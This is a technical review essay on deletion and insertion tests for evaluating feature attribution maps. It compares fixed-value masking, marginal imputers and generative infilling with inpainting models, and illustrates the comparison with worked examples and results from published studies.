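# Generative infilling and fixed-value masking in deletion tests of feature attributions

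## How deletion tests work and why removed features need a replacement

Feature attribution methods are techniques for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. If an image classifier labels a photograph "goldfish", for example, an attribution method scores each pixel, or each small patch of pixels, by how much it contributed to that label. For a text model, the method scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The complete set of scores is called an attribution map, and people usually view it as a heatmap laid over the input. Many such methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. They can't be checked against correct scores because, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, nobody has the "perfect" scores for a real model.

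Deletion tests are the usual way to check an attribution map when the correct attributions are unknown. If the map is right about which pixels matter, removing those pixels should make the prediction much worse. But a classifier needs a value in every position, so the test has to replace the removed pixels with something. Fixed-value masking puts the same constant, such as grey, in every removed position. Generative infilling uses a generative model to produce a plausible replacement based on the remaining pixels or words. The two methods can give quite different results for the same map and model, which raises the question of how far to trust each result.

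### What the test is supposed to measure

Deletion tests aim to measure faithfulness, which *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the pixels that a map ranks as important really are important to the model. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the map looks to a person. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text models, makes the same distinction for rationales, the snippets of text that supposedly support an output. A reader may find a rationale convincing even if it played no part in the prediction.

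*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. A classifier might recognise the car partly by the road. A map that highlights the road would then be correct, but it would score lower when compared with a box that a human annotator drew around the car. A test of faithfulness therefore has to use the model itself.

### The procedure

In its basic form the test runs like this:

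1. Run the model on the untouched input and note the probability of the predicted class.
2. Sort the features by their scores in the attribution map, highest first.
3. Replace the top few per cent with filler, run the model again and note the new probability.
4. Carry on down the list.
5. Plot the probabilities against the share of features removed, and take the area under the curve (AUC).

A steep fall gives a small area, and a small area counts as good. With $x^{(k)}$ for the input after $k$ removal steps and $f_c$ for the model's output for class $c$, the area is essentially an average:

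$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} f_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, gave the test this general form. They built on an earlier version that flipped single black-or-white pixels, which is why the test is also called pixel flipping. They divided images into 9 × 9 pixel regions and overwrote the top 100, covering 15.7% of the image, with random colours. Because the colours were random, they repeated the process ten times. Their score was the average drop from the starting output, which equals $f_c(x^{(0)})$ minus the AUC above, so a higher score is better.

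Whoever runs the test chooses most of the details. Nielsen and colleagues removed pixels in 5% steps up to 45% and tracked accuracy over 5,000 small photographs. They also tested a "map" of random noise, since a map that does no better than a random order has not identified the pixels that matter. Gevaert and colleagues stopped at 15%, arguing that removing more pixels makes the image less like anything in the training data. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) goes up to 90% in 128 levels. The step size can also matter a lot. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with enormous images in which the evidence may cover less than 0.01% of the area, so an ordinary first step removes all of it and the curve can no longer show whether the map ranked it first. The paper's remedy is to space the steps logarithmically.

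Deletion can also start with the least relevant features. In most-relevant-first deletion (MoRF or MIF), the output should collapse early. In least-relevant-first deletion (LeRF or LIF), it should hold up for as long as possible, so a large area under the curve is good. *What Pixels Are Enough?* uses least-relevant-first order for its main pixel deletion. Samek and colleagues also proposed measuring the gap between the two curves, and *MambaLIFT* (2026) scores maps by the difference between the two areas.

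Insertion is deletion in reverse. It starts from an input with every feature removed and restores the top-ranked features first, so the output should rise quickly and a large area under the curve is good. Gevaert and colleagues note that inserting the $k$ most important of $d$ features leaves the same image as removing the $d-k$ least important ones. Most-relevant-first insertion and least-relevant-first deletion are therefore the same measurement when run over all features with the same filler, but the fillers often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant grey for deletion and a heavily blurred copy of the image for insertion, because they worried that the classifier might classify an oval piece of image on a plain canvas as a balloon. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two tests into a single number, insertion AUC minus deletion AUC.

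Text has its own vocabulary for the same idea. DeYoung and colleagues define comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability once the rationale is gone:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the model's probability for class $j$ on text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale $r$. High comprehensiveness means the rationale mattered. Sufficiency measures whether the rationale alone is enough to support the prediction. If the rationale consists of the top-scoring tokens of an attribution map, comprehensiveness corresponds to one point on the most-relevant-first curve, and sufficiency to one point near the far end of the least-relevant-first curve.

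Whether a high or low deletion AUC is better depends on what a paper plots. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time for 20 steps and plots the probability that the predicted class flips. With a good map, the class flips early, so a high deletion AUC is better in that paper.

### What goes into the hole

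As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) explain in *Explaining by Removing*, a trained classifier is a function of all its features, but a deletion test needs a function of only a subset $S$, whose output doesn't depend on the other features' values. Almost no classifier comes with such a function, so the tester has to build one from the existing classifier.

The general recipe, in the notation of Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, is to fill the gap with random draws and average:

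$$f_c(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{X_{\bar S}\sim q}\Big[f_c\big(x_S,\, X_{\bar S}\big)\Big]$$

The kept features are $x_S$, and the replacements for the removed features are $X_{\bar S}$. The distribution $q$ that supplies the replacements is the imputer, also called the baseline, removal operator or occlusion strategy in some papers. The fillers differ only in their choice of $q$.

If $q$ puts all its weight on a single value, the average needs only one run of the model. Zero filling gives $f_c(x_S, 0)$, and any other default $r$ gives $f_c(x_S, r_{\bar S})$.

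If $q$ is the distribution of the missing features over the training data, whatever the kept features happen to be, the imputer is marginal: $q = p(X_{\bar S})$. In practice one cuts the missing region out of a random training image and pastes it in. A dog's head might give way to a bus window. (A constant is marginal too, in the sense that it ignores what remains.)

If $q$ depends on the kept features, the imputer is conditional, with $q = p(X_{\bar S} \mid x_S)$, and the replacements have to fit their surroundings. Blücher and colleagues observe that with the exact conditional distribution, the average becomes $p(c \mid x_S)$, the probability of the class given only the kept features. This seems to be exactly what a deletion test should measure. Nobody has the exact conditional distribution of photographs or English sentences, but inpainting models and masked language models approximate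 it.

These are the imputers that come up most:

- Zeros. For raw pixels this means black. Many image models take inputs shifted so that the dataset average is zero, and then zero filling and mean filling are the same thing.
- The mean colour, usually one value per colour channel over the whole dataset. As Gevaert and colleagues note, a pixel that was already close to the mean hardly changes.
- Blur, which swaps each removed pixel for an average of its neighbourhood in the original image. It takes out edges and texture but, as Covert and colleagues warn, leaves large smooth objects such as mountains in place.
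- Noise: random colours, drawn for instance from a uniform distribution. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) uses noise specific to each image.
- Training patches, the marginal imputer described above. The content is natural and the context is wrong.
- Interpolation from neighbours, which computes the missing pixels from the ones still standing around them. A test known as ROAD does this with a linear rule plus a little noise, and Blücher and colleagues use a classical inpainting algorithm from a standard image-processing library.
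- A generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator that learns by competing with a second network whose job is to tell its output from real pictures. For infilling, it receives the image with the hole and returns a finished one.
- A diffusion model, which starts from noise and cleans it up step by step into a picture, with the kept pixels as a guide. Blücher and colleagues use one that gets no class label, so nobody tells it what the image is supposed to show.
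- For text, a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides. The tester replaces the removed word with one of its predictions. The fixed-value counterpart is to leave the special mask token where the word was.

Blur doesn't quite belong on the list because, as Covert and colleagues point out, a blurred region still depends on the pixels it replaces. The output therefore isn't a function of the kept features alone, and the formula above doesn't describe it. The same is strictly true of the image-wide mean that *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) tries, although the removed pixels affect that replacement only through an average.

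The formula also averages over many draws, and with a generator, each draw requires generating a replacement and running the model on it. Some methods use only one draw, including FIDO-CA, which appears in Covert and colleagues' survey and fills regions from a conditional generative model.

A few architectures allow features to be removed without imputing replacements. A vision transformer handles an image as a sequence of patches, and one can leave patches out of the sequence or block the model's attention to them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, uses attention masking in its main experiments as the most principled option. Most other models don't support attention masking.

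Plain fillers are still in routine use. *MambaLIFT* chose mean colour in advance as the filler for its main protocol, then repeated the evaluation on the same attribution maps with a Gaussian blur as a check. *What Pixels Are Enough?* fills with the channel mean and also runs ROAD.

### One map, two curves

In this invented example, a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog". The tester cuts the photograph into four patches, which an attribution map ranks in the order head, body, grass, sky. The tester removes the patches in that order, once by covering them with grey squares and once by filling them with a generative infiller.

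| Patches removed | Grey filling | Infilling |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| head | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| head, body | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| head, body, grass | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| all four | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.54 |

(Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area gives 0.30 and 0.55, so the exact convention isn't what makes the difference.)

Both columns use the same map and model. The map looks excellent with grey filling, because removing the head cuts the probability by more than half, but with infilling the head seems barely to matter.

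One explanation is that the grey square itself, rather than the missing head, causes some of the fall from 0.9 to 0.4. The classifier was not trained on photographs with grey squares, so the masked image is out-of-distribution. (When a filler's appearance pushes predictions towards particular classes, the effect is called missingness bias.) If this explanation is right, the infilled curve measures the effect of removing features more accurately.

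The other explanation is restoration, meaning that the infiller undoes the deletion. For a furry body on a lawn, the most plausible fill is a dog's head. Its pixels differ from those of the original head, but the image is still classified as a dog. If so, the grey curve is closer to the truth, and 0.8 badly understates how much the head mattered.

Both things could be happening at once, and the two columns can't show in what proportion, because any proportion is compatible with the same ten numbers. Working that out requires other evidence, such as how the model's output changes when grey squares cover patches that don't matter, or what the infiller generated.

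*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* reports that deletion curves for the same explanation method, Grad-CAM, differ visibly depending on the replacement. *On the notion of missingness* studies medical images, where the classifier picks up subtle patterns that almost any pixel replacement disturbs. The test results changed with the filler, and a drop might come from the filler rather than the importance of the removed pixels, so the paper abandons such tests as a meaningful measure in its setting. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) explains that the reference image, the masking operator and the step size jointly define the path of inputs along which the metric evaluates a map, so an AUC depends on both the map and the path.

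In the breast MRI study, the choice of replacement affected the ranking of explanation methods as well as their scores. Grad-CAM and another method, Gradient Attention Rollout, consistently had the best deletion scores, but which of the two did better depended on the replacement. This matters because deletion tests mostly serve to compare explanation methods. If infilling had added 0.20 to every method's AUC, the ranking would have stayed the same and the shift would have done little harm.

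### Two jobs for the same tool

Imputers are used in both attribution methods and deletion tests, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Many attribution methods remove features themselves. The simplest, occlusion, blanks out one patch at a time and scores it by the drop in the output. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, remove patches in many different combinations and average the change that each patch makes. Covert and colleagues count 26 methods of this general kind, and their catalogue covers the fillers that these attribution methods use. A deletion test starts with an existing map, made by any method, and uses the imputer only to help grade it.

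A poor imputer causes different problems in an attribution method and in a deletion test. In an attribution method it produces a bad map, while in a deletion test it can give a good map a low score or a bad map a high one. This report is about deletion tests, but much of the evidence on imputers comes from work on attribution methods and carries over only partly. Measurements of how far grey patches shift a classifier's predictions apply to both uses, because they depend only on the classifier and the patches. But a finding that people consider maps made with infilling more sensible is about plausibility, and is almost no help in deciding which imputer makes the test score maps correctly.

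An attribution map has an advantage when the deletion test uses the same imputer that made the map. Blücher and colleagues computed Shapley values with several imputers and scored each map by the difference between the areas under its least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves. A random map scores zero on this measure, and their best map scored 0.47. When the test used mean filling, maps made with mean filling came first, and maps made with the classical inpainting algorithm scored about 0.04 lower. When the test used the inpainting algorithm, the order reversed and the mean-filled maps scored 0.07 lower. The advantage was modest, and even the mismatched Shapley maps beat every other type of method in the comparison. But a new attribution method that fills with grey and wins a grey-filled deletion test gets some of its score from the matching fill.

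## The case for fixed values and other replacements that ignore the image

Constant fillers look unnatural because photographs rarely contain grey squares. But unlike an inpainting model, they need almost no computation, give the same result on every run, and let anyone check what filled the hole. Most importantly, a constant can't restore what the tester removed, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the image.

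### Cost and simplicity

A deletion test needs a new fill at every step for every map, because each map removes different pixels. *What Pixels Are Enough?* compares ten attribution methods. With 50 removal steps per method, for example, that comparison would need 500 filled images for a single photograph. Filling an image with the channel mean only requires overwriting the removed pixels. A diffusion model would have to generate 500 images, or several times as many if the tester averaged over several draws.

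Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, introduced the ROAD test and timed it on small photographs. Evaluating one explanation method took 18.0 seconds with a fixed value and 33.3 seconds with ROAD's interpolation from neighbouring pixels. They also trained a GAN to fill in the pixels. Across 16 combinations of two training settings, the worst reconstruction error was almost six times the best. The GAN's fills looked the most natural of the three and were the hardest to detect. Rong and colleagues still recommended interpolation, because the GAN took a lot of computation, needed tuning and did badly once most of the pixels had been removed.

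Generative infilling also requires choosing a generator. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), which explains the output of a seal detector, compares four inpainting models. It chooses Stable Diffusion by visual inspection, because two of the other models often left unrealistic or incomplete fills and the third was inconsistent. That is a reasonable way to pick an image editor, but in a deletion test the generator is part of the measurement. Two groups that judged the fills differently could choose different generators and report different scores for the same attribution map. Filling with the dataset mean leaves much less room for such differences.

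Simple rules are also easy to inspect. Even ROAD's interpolation, which does use the surrounding pixels, fits on one line:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The tester writes this equation for every missing pixel, solves all the equations together and adds a little noise. The equation gives a rough idea of what the method can restore, since it can extend a colour across a gap but can't reconstruct a dog's head.

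### Why the kept features should not choose the filler

There is also an argument from principle. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for drawing the removed features from their ordinary distribution, without conditioning on the features that remain. Their paper is about Shapley values, which are a way to make attributions rather than test them, but its main example converts easily into a deletion test.

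Suppose a model has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, and in the data the two are always equal, with both values equally common. The model returns the first input, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the second input has no effect on the output. With a marginal imputer, the second input's Shapley value is zero. With a conditional imputer, it is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, which is 1/4 when both inputs are 1, because the first input can be inferred from the second.

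Suppose we run a deletion test on two maps for the input (1, 1). The correct map ranks $x_1$ first and the wrong map ranks $x_2$ first.

| Imputer and map | Nothing removed | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, correct map | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marginal, wrong map | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, correct map | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conditional, wrong map | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the tester removes $x_1$, the conditional imputer restores its value from $x_2$. The two maps therefore get identical curves with the conditional imputer and different curves only with the marginal imputer.

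Janzing and colleagues justify the marginal choice in causal terms. A model's inputs cause its output, whatever the relations between the corresponding things in the world. To find out what some inputs do, one sets them by hand and leaves the rest alone. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value set by hand, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

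and the right-hand side is the marginal average from the previous section. Conditioning would change the other inputs too, and then nobody could tell which change moved the output.

The argument has two gaps when the model is an image classifier. First, marginal draws produce pairs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. This does not matter in the example, because the formula for $f$ holds everywhere, but a neural network was never trained on such inputs, so its output on them may be arbitrary. Second, the argument supports averaging the output over many random draws rather than using a single constant. For a linear model the two agree if the constant is the mean, since the average output equals the output at the average input. For a deep network they can differ greatly, so the causal argument supports pasting in patches from random training images more strongly than filling with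 grey.

### Simple fillers in current work

Plain fillers are still common in new papers. *DEX-AR* (2026), an explanation method for models that answer in text about images, replaces the top pixels with the dataset mean in steps of 10%. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) also uses mean filling. It deletes high-scoring pixels inside the target object and, separately, those outside it, to measure how much the model's output for the object depends on its surroundings. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proposes an attribution method that relies on generative flows, but its deletion test fills with zeros or blur. The paper notes that zeros can create unnatural black patches and that blur also changes the data distribution.

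Some recent work uses the test as a training target. *Learn to Rank* (2026) makes the sorting step differentiable, so a network can learn to produce maps with a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the same two areas and picks zeros, noise or blur at random for each training batch. This training needs a great many masked images, so it is even more important that the filler is fast to compute. The choice of filler also affects the result more, because the maps adapt to it.

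*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a reporting checklist, praises insertion and deletion curves for needing no human annotation but warns that both depend on the replacement value. One response is to report results with more than one filler. *What Pixels Are Enough?* does this because constant masking can shift the distribution. With mean filling on one vision transformer, its own method scores an AUC of 68.1 and the runner-up 61.9. When ROAD fills in everything except the top 10% of pixels, the class probability is 74.2% for the paper's method and 56.4% for the same runner-up. It is reassuring that the method leads with both fillers, although the measurements differ in more than the filler, since the AUC covers most of a curve and the ROAD result is a single point.

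Another response is to train the classifier on images that contain the filler. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* fills masked regions with random noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image, and trains the classifier on both noise-masked and ordinary images. Its deletion test then uses a kind of filler that was in the training data. This removes much of the objection to simple fillers, but only for testers who can train the classifier, and most have to use the model as it is.

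### Two requirements that pull against each other

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) give the fullest recent defence of fillers that ignore the image. They object that the choice among existing fillers favours some attribution methods over others. They argue that a good filler should remove as much meaningful information as possible from the region it covers while keeping the image in-distribution.

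They measure removal by how far the model's logits fall, the logits being the raw class scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. If the filler has removed the evidence, the logits should be low.

For the other requirement they use the distance to the nearest training example. They don't compare pixels, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel. They compare the model's internal features. Writing $h(x)$ for the features that the model computes from image $x$, the score of a partly filled image $x'$ is

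$$\text{OOD}(x') = \min_i \,\lVert h(x') - h(x_i)\rVert,$$

where $x_i$ runs over the training images. A large distance means that the model has turned the filled image into something unlike anything it produced for a training image.

Picard and colleagues ran the tests on more than 20,000 explanations, for a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with eleven fillers:

- single colours: zero, the dataset mean, the dataset median and a random colour;
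- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution;
- the average colour of the image itself;
- the removed pixels, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- the image with its frequency content scrambled, in one of two ways.

None of the eleven met both requirements. The fillers that lowered the logits most also pushed the images furthest from the training data, and those that kept the images close left more of the information in place. Shuffling shows why. If the tester removes an orange goldfish and shuffles its pixels, the image keeps its colours, and the orange alone may be enough for the classifier. (The last five fillers in the list all draw on the image in some way, so the eleven are simple but they don't all ignore the image.)

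The trade-off may come partly from how they measured it. Low logits don't prove that information has been removed, because an image may also produce low logits just by being strange. A filler that only made the image strange could therefore score well on removal and badly on distance, which is the pattern they found. The original problem with deletion tests is separating the effect of lost information from the effect of strangeness, and the logit measure doesn't solve it.

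### Where insertion and deletion get their scores

Picard and colleagues also recorded the distance at each step of both tests. On average, about 80% of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the Deletion score came from images still fairly close to the training data.

The difference arises because Insertion starts from filler and Deletion starts from the original image. With a good map, Insertion raises the output after restoring a few pixels, so much of the area under the curve accumulates while the image is still mostly filler. Deletion lowers the output early, so little area is added once the image is mostly filler.

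On this account, Insertion largely rewards maps that return the model to normal behaviour in the fewest steps. Picard and colleagues think this is why Insertion ranked methods more consistently across fillers than Deletion did, and they don't count that consistency in Insertion's favour.

The contrast between the two tests is better supported than the exact figure of 80%. In the plot behind that figure, 80% is the share of the area chosen for marking, and the finding is that the marked steps fall mostly where distances are high. Distance is also a matter of degree, with no natural threshold at which an image becomes out-of-distribution.

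The contrast partly supports fixed fillers. If most of the Deletion score comes from images with little filler, unnatural filler is less likely to distort it. But this applies only to most-relevant-first deletion. Least-relevant-first deletion, including the main pixel-deletion test in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, should have the same problem as Insertion, because the two match when they use the same filler.

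### The husky on the snow

An inpainting model should produce more natural images than any of the eleven fillers, but Picard and colleagues reject inpainting because of a well-known example from earlier work on explanations. In that example, a classifier relies on the snow in the background to tell huskies from wolves.

Suppose such a classifier is given a photo of a husky on snow and bases its prediction entirely on the snow. A faithful map highlights the snow, so a deletion test removes snow first. The inpainter fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image still shows a dog in a snowy field. The prediction hardly changes, and the faithful map gets a bad score. If a different map highlights the dog, the inpainter replaces the dog with snow as well, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses.

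A grey filler would have handled this case correctly. Grey squares would have covered the snow that the classifier relied on, and its output would have fallen. Picard and colleagues conclude that a filler must not depend on the image. They say an inpainter might be acceptable for a classifier that uses only the animal, but a tester can't assume that, because the test is meant to find out what the classifier uses.

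The example convincingly shows that this can happen, but not how often. How much snow comes back would depend on the inpainter and on how much snow is still visible. If the whole background were removed, the inpainter might put the dog on a lawn.

Picard and colleagues did not measure it either. None of their eleven fillers is a generative model, so their plot of removal against distance does not include inpainting. Their evidence against inpainting is a couple of illustrations, whereas they tested simple fillers on thousands of explanations. One illustration shows the husky with its snow refilled. Another, in an appendix, shows a diffusion model filling two very different masks, one of scattered random pixels and one with a clear structure. The two finished images have the same content, from which Picard and colleagues infer that both maps would get the same deletion score. That would be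 a serious failure, since a random map and a structured one ought to score differently, but they report no scores for this example. They allow that conditional fillers may become reliable enough in future.

### An image with no activations

If the filler must ignore the image and no simple filler meets every requirement, another source is needed. Picard and colleagues propose deriving the filler from the classifier. They search for an image that produces activations of zero in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.

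The final layer of such a classifier is linear and computes the logits as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the output of the penultimate layer, $W$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a fixed offset for each class. If $h = 0$, the logits equal $b$ and nothing in the image affects the result, so the image is in that sense empty for this model.

The search works with frequencies rather than pixels. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (how far it is shifted). Picard and colleagues fix the magnitudes $r$ at their average over the dataset, which keeps the result statistically similar to a photograph, and adjust only the phases $\varphi$:

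$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert_2^2, \qquad x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi^*})$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $f_\ell$ is the model up to the penultimate layer, and $x^*$ is the finished filler. The tester computes $x^*$ once per model and copies pixels from it into the holes, as with grey.

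The filler images for nine models looked very different from one another, so what counts as empty depends on the model. Picard and colleagues report that their filler removed information more effectively than the simple ones while staying closer to the training data. They also note that the search may not find the best solution, because the problem has many local minima, and that using a filler that ignores the image makes some trade-off between these two requirements unavoidable.

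Their comparison is also less independent than it looks. A complete canvas of this filler gets low logits more or less by construction, because zero activations produce low logits. Its distance score also has a ceiling, because when $h = 0$, the distance to the nearest training example is the length of the shortest training feature vector. The objective covers only the complete canvas, while a deletion test pastes fragments of it between pieces of a photograph. Nothing in the formula makes these fragments empty, although most of the Deletion score depends on them.

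The optimised filler also lacks some of the original advantages. It requires access to the model's internals, and each model needs its own filler, so comparing two classifiers would also mean comparing two fillers.

### Ignoring the image is not the same as being neutral

Simple fillers are often considered neutral. *IBO* (2024), a paper on evaluating explanations for microscope images of tissue, describes the dataset mean as a "neutral replacement". The mean favours no particular photograph, but it may still bias the classifier's output.

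Picard and colleagues checked by giving a classifier nothing but filler. They filled the whole image with each of eight fillers and looked at the top five classes. An empty image ought to produce roughly equal scores for every class. In their main text they write that the model confidently predicted classes for most of the fillers, while the appendix with the details mentions high scores for some of them. On either description, a filler can carry evidence of its own as far as the model is concerned. People see a grey rectangle as something covering the picture, but a classifier has no class for "covered" and has to treat the grey as part of the scene. (How large the resulting missingness bias gets is a separate matter.)

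This weakens the husky argument without refuting it. A grey fill can't put the snow back, but if the classifier associates large flat areas with one of its classes, the output may change for reasons unrelated to snow. Flat fills are also easy to detect. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to tell filled pixels from original ones, and it made almost no mistakes when the fill was a fixed value. The classifier can therefore still detect the outline of the removed region.

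Some of the bias cancels when the test compares several maps of the same image. Every deletion curve ends at the same image of pure filler, so the classifier's prediction there adds the same amount to every map's score. The bias from earlier steps may not cancel, because one map may leave a compact grey block and another scattered grey dots, and the classifier may respond differently to each.

Running the model once on an image of pure filler takes very little compute, and a confident prediction is a good reason to choose another filler. An unconfident prediction is weaker evidence that the filler is suitable, because it doesn't show how the model responds to the blocks and dots that the test produces.

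## The case for filling removed image regions with a generative model

A deletion test is meant to show what a classifier would predict without a given region of an image. Researchers who fill the region with a generative model also require that the classifier be given only images that could occur. This requires a conditional imputer, which draws the replacement from $p(\text{removed} \mid \text{kept})$.

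### Why the rest of the image should choose the filler

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, give the example of a photo that a classifier labels "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowers the probability to 0.391. Greying out the background, with the car still in view, lowers it to 0.003. This is probably because the classifier couldn't recognize a car surrounded by grey shapes, rather than because the background matters far more than the car. When Agarwal and Nguyen filled the same regions with an inpainting model, the probability fell less.

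They found the same pattern in larger samples. They slid a 53 × 53 square across 1,000 photos and recorded how much the probability changed when the square was outside the object's bounding box. The average change was 0.09 with a grey square and 0.04 with an inpainted one. They also greyed out random pieces of 200 photos, 500 times each. The classifier labelled about a fifth of the resulting images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). When the pieces were inpainted instead, the labels were spread almost evenly.

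Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, turn this into a principle. A classifier's behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs is ill-defined, they argue, so an explanation that relies on such inputs is unsatisfactory. To find the output without a region, one should average over everything the region could plausibly have contained:

$$p(c \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar S}} p(x_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(c \mid x_S, x_{\bar S})$$

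Suppose $x$ is a photo of a harbour, with $x_S$ the kept part and $x_{\bar S}$ the removed part. Three quarters of the plausible fills for $x_{\bar S}$ show water, and the classifier gives "ferry" a probability of 0.2 on these. The other quarter show a hull, and the classifier gives "ferry" a probability of 0.8 on those. The average probability of "ferry" over the plausible fills is then 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

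This conflicts with the causal argument that Janzing and colleagues make for ignoring the kept features. In their example of two inputs that are always equal, removing $x_1$ doesn't change the conditional average, even though the model uses only $x_1$. That is the correct answer to Chang and colleagues' question, because anyone who can see $x_2$ already knows $x_1$. But Janzing and colleagues want to know which input the model uses, and a test of faithfulness is closer to their question. This mismatch is the main theoretical weakness of conditional filling. Its advantage is that it never needs the model's output on a pair like (1, 0), which never occurs in the model's training data.

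### From Gaussian patches to GANs

The idea predates good image generators. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) scored each part of an image by how far the log-odds of the class fell when that part was unknown. The method they built on drew the missing values from their overall distribution, as Janzing and colleagues later recommended. Zintgraf and colleagues considered this only a "very crude approximation" of the conditional distribution, because a pixel's value depends heavily on its neighbours.

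Their own simple approximation assumed that a pixel depends mostly on nearby pixels, and in the same way everywhere in the image, so one model of small patches could serve every position. They fitted a multivariate normal distribution to 14 × 14 patches and used it to fill a 10 × 10 hole from the two-pixel border around it, drawing ten fills per hole. Processing one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the classifier. The resulting maps were more concentrated on the object than the maps from marginal sampling, which gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

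Zintgraf and colleagues acknowledge that, with conditional sampling, a pixel scores highly only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from its surroundings. They consider this an improvement, since predictable pixels are redundant. But in a deletion test, removing a pixel the classifier relies on may have no effect, simply because the pixel can be predicted from its neighbours.

Chang and colleagues replaced the Gaussian patches with a GAN that can fill large, irregular holes. Their attribution method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the classification when the GAN fills in the rest. Each pixel has its own probability of removal, which starts at 0.5. For each of 300 batches, FIDO draws random masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. This takes about a minute per image, and the final probabilities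 are the attribution map.

They then ran what may be the first deletion test with generative infilling. On 1,533 ImageNet photos, they removed pixels in each map's order of importance, filled the gaps with the same GAN and counted how many pixels they had to remove for a given drop in the log-odds. FIDO with the GAN, known as FIDO-CA, needed the fewest. They acknowledge that a method built with this GAN may be better suited to a test that uses it, but point out that two FIDO variants with other context-based fillers (a different generator and a plain average of nearby pixels) also beat the maps made with grey, blur or noise. This eases the concern somewhat, although both fillers also use the surrounding pixels and so differ only partly from the GAN used in the test.

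In another experiment, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images. The classifier kept a higher probability for the correct class when a generator filled the gaps than when a simple filler did. They reason that random removal shouldn't destroy the evidence for the class, so a good filler should not change the prediction. But a generator that reconstructed the missing pixels would also produce this result.

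Chang and colleagues also note that their method is limited by how well the generator models the conditional distribution, and they expected better generators to ease this limit. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that existing generative infillers regularise the explanations too much. It keeps FIDO's search but fills the removed regions with knockoffs, which are synthetic copies of the features that preserve the correlations among them.

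### What inpainting removed from 1,000 birds

Agarwal and Nguyen took three existing attribution methods and swapped their grey or blurred filler for the output of DeepFill-v1, the same inpainting GAN that FIDO-CA uses. One method slides a square across the image, another (LIME) removes random groups of regions, and the third searches for the smallest area whose removal destroys the prediction. (They had to simplify the third before inpainting helped it.)

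Researchers cut the bird out of 1,000 photos, filled the hole in four ways and ran a classifier on the results to check how well each method removes an object.

| Filling | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original photo | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Blurred birds remained three times as recognisable as inpainted ones and greyed birds 1.5 times, though Agarwal and Nguyen give the threefold figure for both. Noise left even fewer birds recognisable than inpainting did, so the experiment doesn't show that inpainting removes objects best. Low accuracy also doesn't prove that the evidence is gone, since a strange image can confuse the classifier too. The stronger argument for inpainting is that it lowered accuracy nearly as much as noise while producing an image that looked like a photograph. Blur, grey and noise all left the bird's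 outline visible.

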